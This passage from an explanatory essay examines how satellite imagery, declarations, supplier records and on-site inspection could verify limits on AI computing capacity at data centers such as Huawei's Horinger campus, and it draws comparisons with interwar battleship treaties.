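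The other two zones have four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, and the analysts put their IT power at 286 MW. As cross-checks, they estimated 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Large sites often have less backup power than they need at peak load, which could explain the lower generator figure.

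The analysts then looked for signs that the buildings were working. One picture seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts", which form when a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and a blade moves in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also mentions cars parked outside. The analysts judged from these signs that three of the four buildings were working by August 2026. A local government notice suggested that the fourth was finished in September, and the analysts expected it to start in December.

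The same page puts the three working buildings at only 170 MW, rising to 216 MW with the fourth. The 216 MW figure is about 76 percent of the estimated 286 MW capacity because Epoch AI applies to the campus the share of server racks reported to be in use across the surrounding development zone. This district-wide average lowers the estimate by about a quarter, and nobody can check it from above.

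The analysts assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it had been selling about four months before. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, which together equal about 81,000 H100s. Their 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents.

This uncertainty doesn't change the main conclusion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has the most computing capacity of any known AI data center, has about 14 times as much as Horinger, and even 141,000 H100s would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. But if a treaty limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same study could not show whether Horinger complied.

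### What the pictures leave open

Each megawatt of IT power supports about 1,240 H100-equivalents at Abilene and about 480 at Horinger, so an observer who measured the power correctly but assumed the wrong chips could misjudge computing capacity by a factor of 2.6. The type of chip also changes the ranking of the largest sites. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana had the most IT power in November 2026, but only the third most computing capacity.

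It was reasonable to assume that a Huawei campus holds Huawei chips, but the assumption is riskier for other Chinese sites. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. Owners can also replace old chips with new ones, much as Japan's refits made the *Kongo* four knots faster without the American attaché noticing.

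Pictures do not show who uses the chips either. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI estimates chip use by five leading developers separately, mainly from their own disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports.

Outsiders have even more difficulty telling what the chips are used for. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia. It intends to use them for inference (running finished models to answer users) and has no current plans to train models there. This information came from people familiar with the project and could not have come from satellite images. DeepSeek could later change how it uses the chips without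 altering the building. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site can also run many tasks at once or divide its chips among several users.

Outsiders can generally detect construction more easily than operation. A study published in September 2026 concluded this about underwater data centers, and the evidence from Horinger suggests that it holds on land too. The analysts could follow each building as it went up, but dated the start of work inside from a few pictures taken weeks or months apart. They also estimate the maximum power a site can draw, and these data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of that on average.

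Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites below about 100 MW, which are harder to find and could together hold a lot of chips. At Abilene's efficiency, 100 MW would support about 124,000 H100-equivalents. The draft AI treaty of 2025 would require states to register and monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. That threshold is more than 7,000 times lower, so satellite pictures could help enforce only a small part of such a treaty.

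A single computing job can also be spread over several sites. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. But Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was linking its Fairwater campus in Atlanta with the one in Wisconsin, hundreds of miles away, to train models across both. Limiting the size of each site would therefore not limit the size of a training run.

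### What verification proposals would add

States could fill many of these gaps by declaring their data centers and the number and type of chips in each. A foreign government could then use lists such as Epoch AI's to ask about any large site that appeared in the pictures but not in the declaration. This works well for campuses of hundreds of megawatts but hardly at all for a data center in a single room.

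Supplier records would help find the rest. Inspectors could compare the number of chips recorded at the fabs with the number that states declared. Trade statistics already allow a crude version of this check. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though the trade figures do not show which data centers received the servers.

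Inspectors could open the servers. Scher and Thiergart, whose work on monitoring fabs also covers data centers, concede that many of the ideal technical tools for verification do not exist yet, but argue that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that 2 percent of the chips at a site were doing work that the owner had not declared, and that inspectors checked 200 chips at random. The chance of missing all of them would be:

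0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018, or less than 2 percent

For this to work, inspectors would have to recognise undeclared work when they saw it. That is the difficult part, because a chip looks the same whichever model it is training.

Baker and colleagues concentrate on this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

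- The first uses security features built into the chips, which could produce trustworthy records of what a chip had run.
- The second and third use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. Such devices could, for example, record network traffic or measure the power a chip draws.
- The last three rely on people, and include whistleblower programmes.

The argument for several layers is that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If each of the six layers independently had a 30 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than once in a thousand times (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007). In practice, the layers would probably share some weaknesses, since the same government might control the building, its staff and the companies that supply the equipment. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested, and that states would need safeguards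 against leaks and abuse.

Whistleblowers are valuable mainly because they may know what a site is for. But their reports can be wrong, as when interwar informants described large Japanese cruisers that did not exist. A government with a right of inspection could check such a report before acting on it.

### Why states might refuse

All these measures require states to accept more scrutiny than they may want. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, argues that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but that the same monitoring can reveal things that make a state easier to attack or defeat. If no level of monitoring can show compliance without exposing a state too much, the states will keep arming even though an agreement would save them money. The paper finds evidence for this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War,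 the great-power rivalries between the world wars, and the Cold War.

The Yamato class fits the argument. A foreign inspector at Kure could not have measured the hull to check its tonnage against the treaty limit without learning its beam, which was one of the facts Japan most wanted to hide from American designers.

At data centers it may be easier to check compliance without exposing secrets, depending on what an agreement limits. An inspector could count chips without learning anything about the models that run on them. Enforcing a rule about what companies may train would be much more intrusive, because the evidence would include the model, the training methods and possibly military work. Scher and Thiergart propose more physical access, which states would find hardest to accept in these cases. Baker and colleagues want to use devices that confirm compliance while keeping the details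 confidential. But the host would have to trust that the devices were not being used to spy, and the inspecting state would have to trust that the host had not tampered with them. Whether engineers can build something that satisfies both sides is probably the most important open question about these proposals.

Declaring a very large site does little harm to security, since anyone can already buy pictures of it. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on similar visibility in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. A comparable AI agreement might limit the power of each site. But given Epoch AI's margin of error, a site estimated at 130 MW could easily be below a 100 MW limit, so a government relying on pictures could confidently accuse another of a violation only if the site was far over the limit.

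No international agreement limiting AI computing appears to exist as of December 2026, so states have not tested any of these measures on one another's data centers for this purpose.

### How this compares with battleships

Foreign navies had few yards to watch, and the Washington Treaty allowed its five parties only 49 battleships of the maximum size between them. Epoch AI's list already has 96 data centers. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A government with its own satellites could watch that many sites. But nobody knows how many smaller data centers there are, whereas there were only a few dozen battleships to find.

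Data centers are also built faster than battleships were. At Horinger, work started in the first building 20 months after the land was cleared. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to reaching a gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years. The battleship *North Carolina* took three and a half years to build. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would grow 64-fold in the same time.

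Estimates therefore go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's figure for Horinger rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents between May and August 2026, when one more building began operating. If states declared their sites once a year, as the 1936 treaty required for building programmes, a declaration could understate a site's computing capacity by half before the next one was due.

A foreign officer could misjudge a battleship's draught by a foot and still get the weight right to about 4 percent. A data center's visible equipment gives its power to within a factor of about 1.4, a wider margin than the excess tonnage Germany hid in the *Bismarck*. The observer then has to identify the chips, because the type of chip changes the computing capacity by a factor of two or more. Unlike a battleship, a data center can also change purpose overnight, since its operator can switch from answering users'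 questions to training a new model by running different software.
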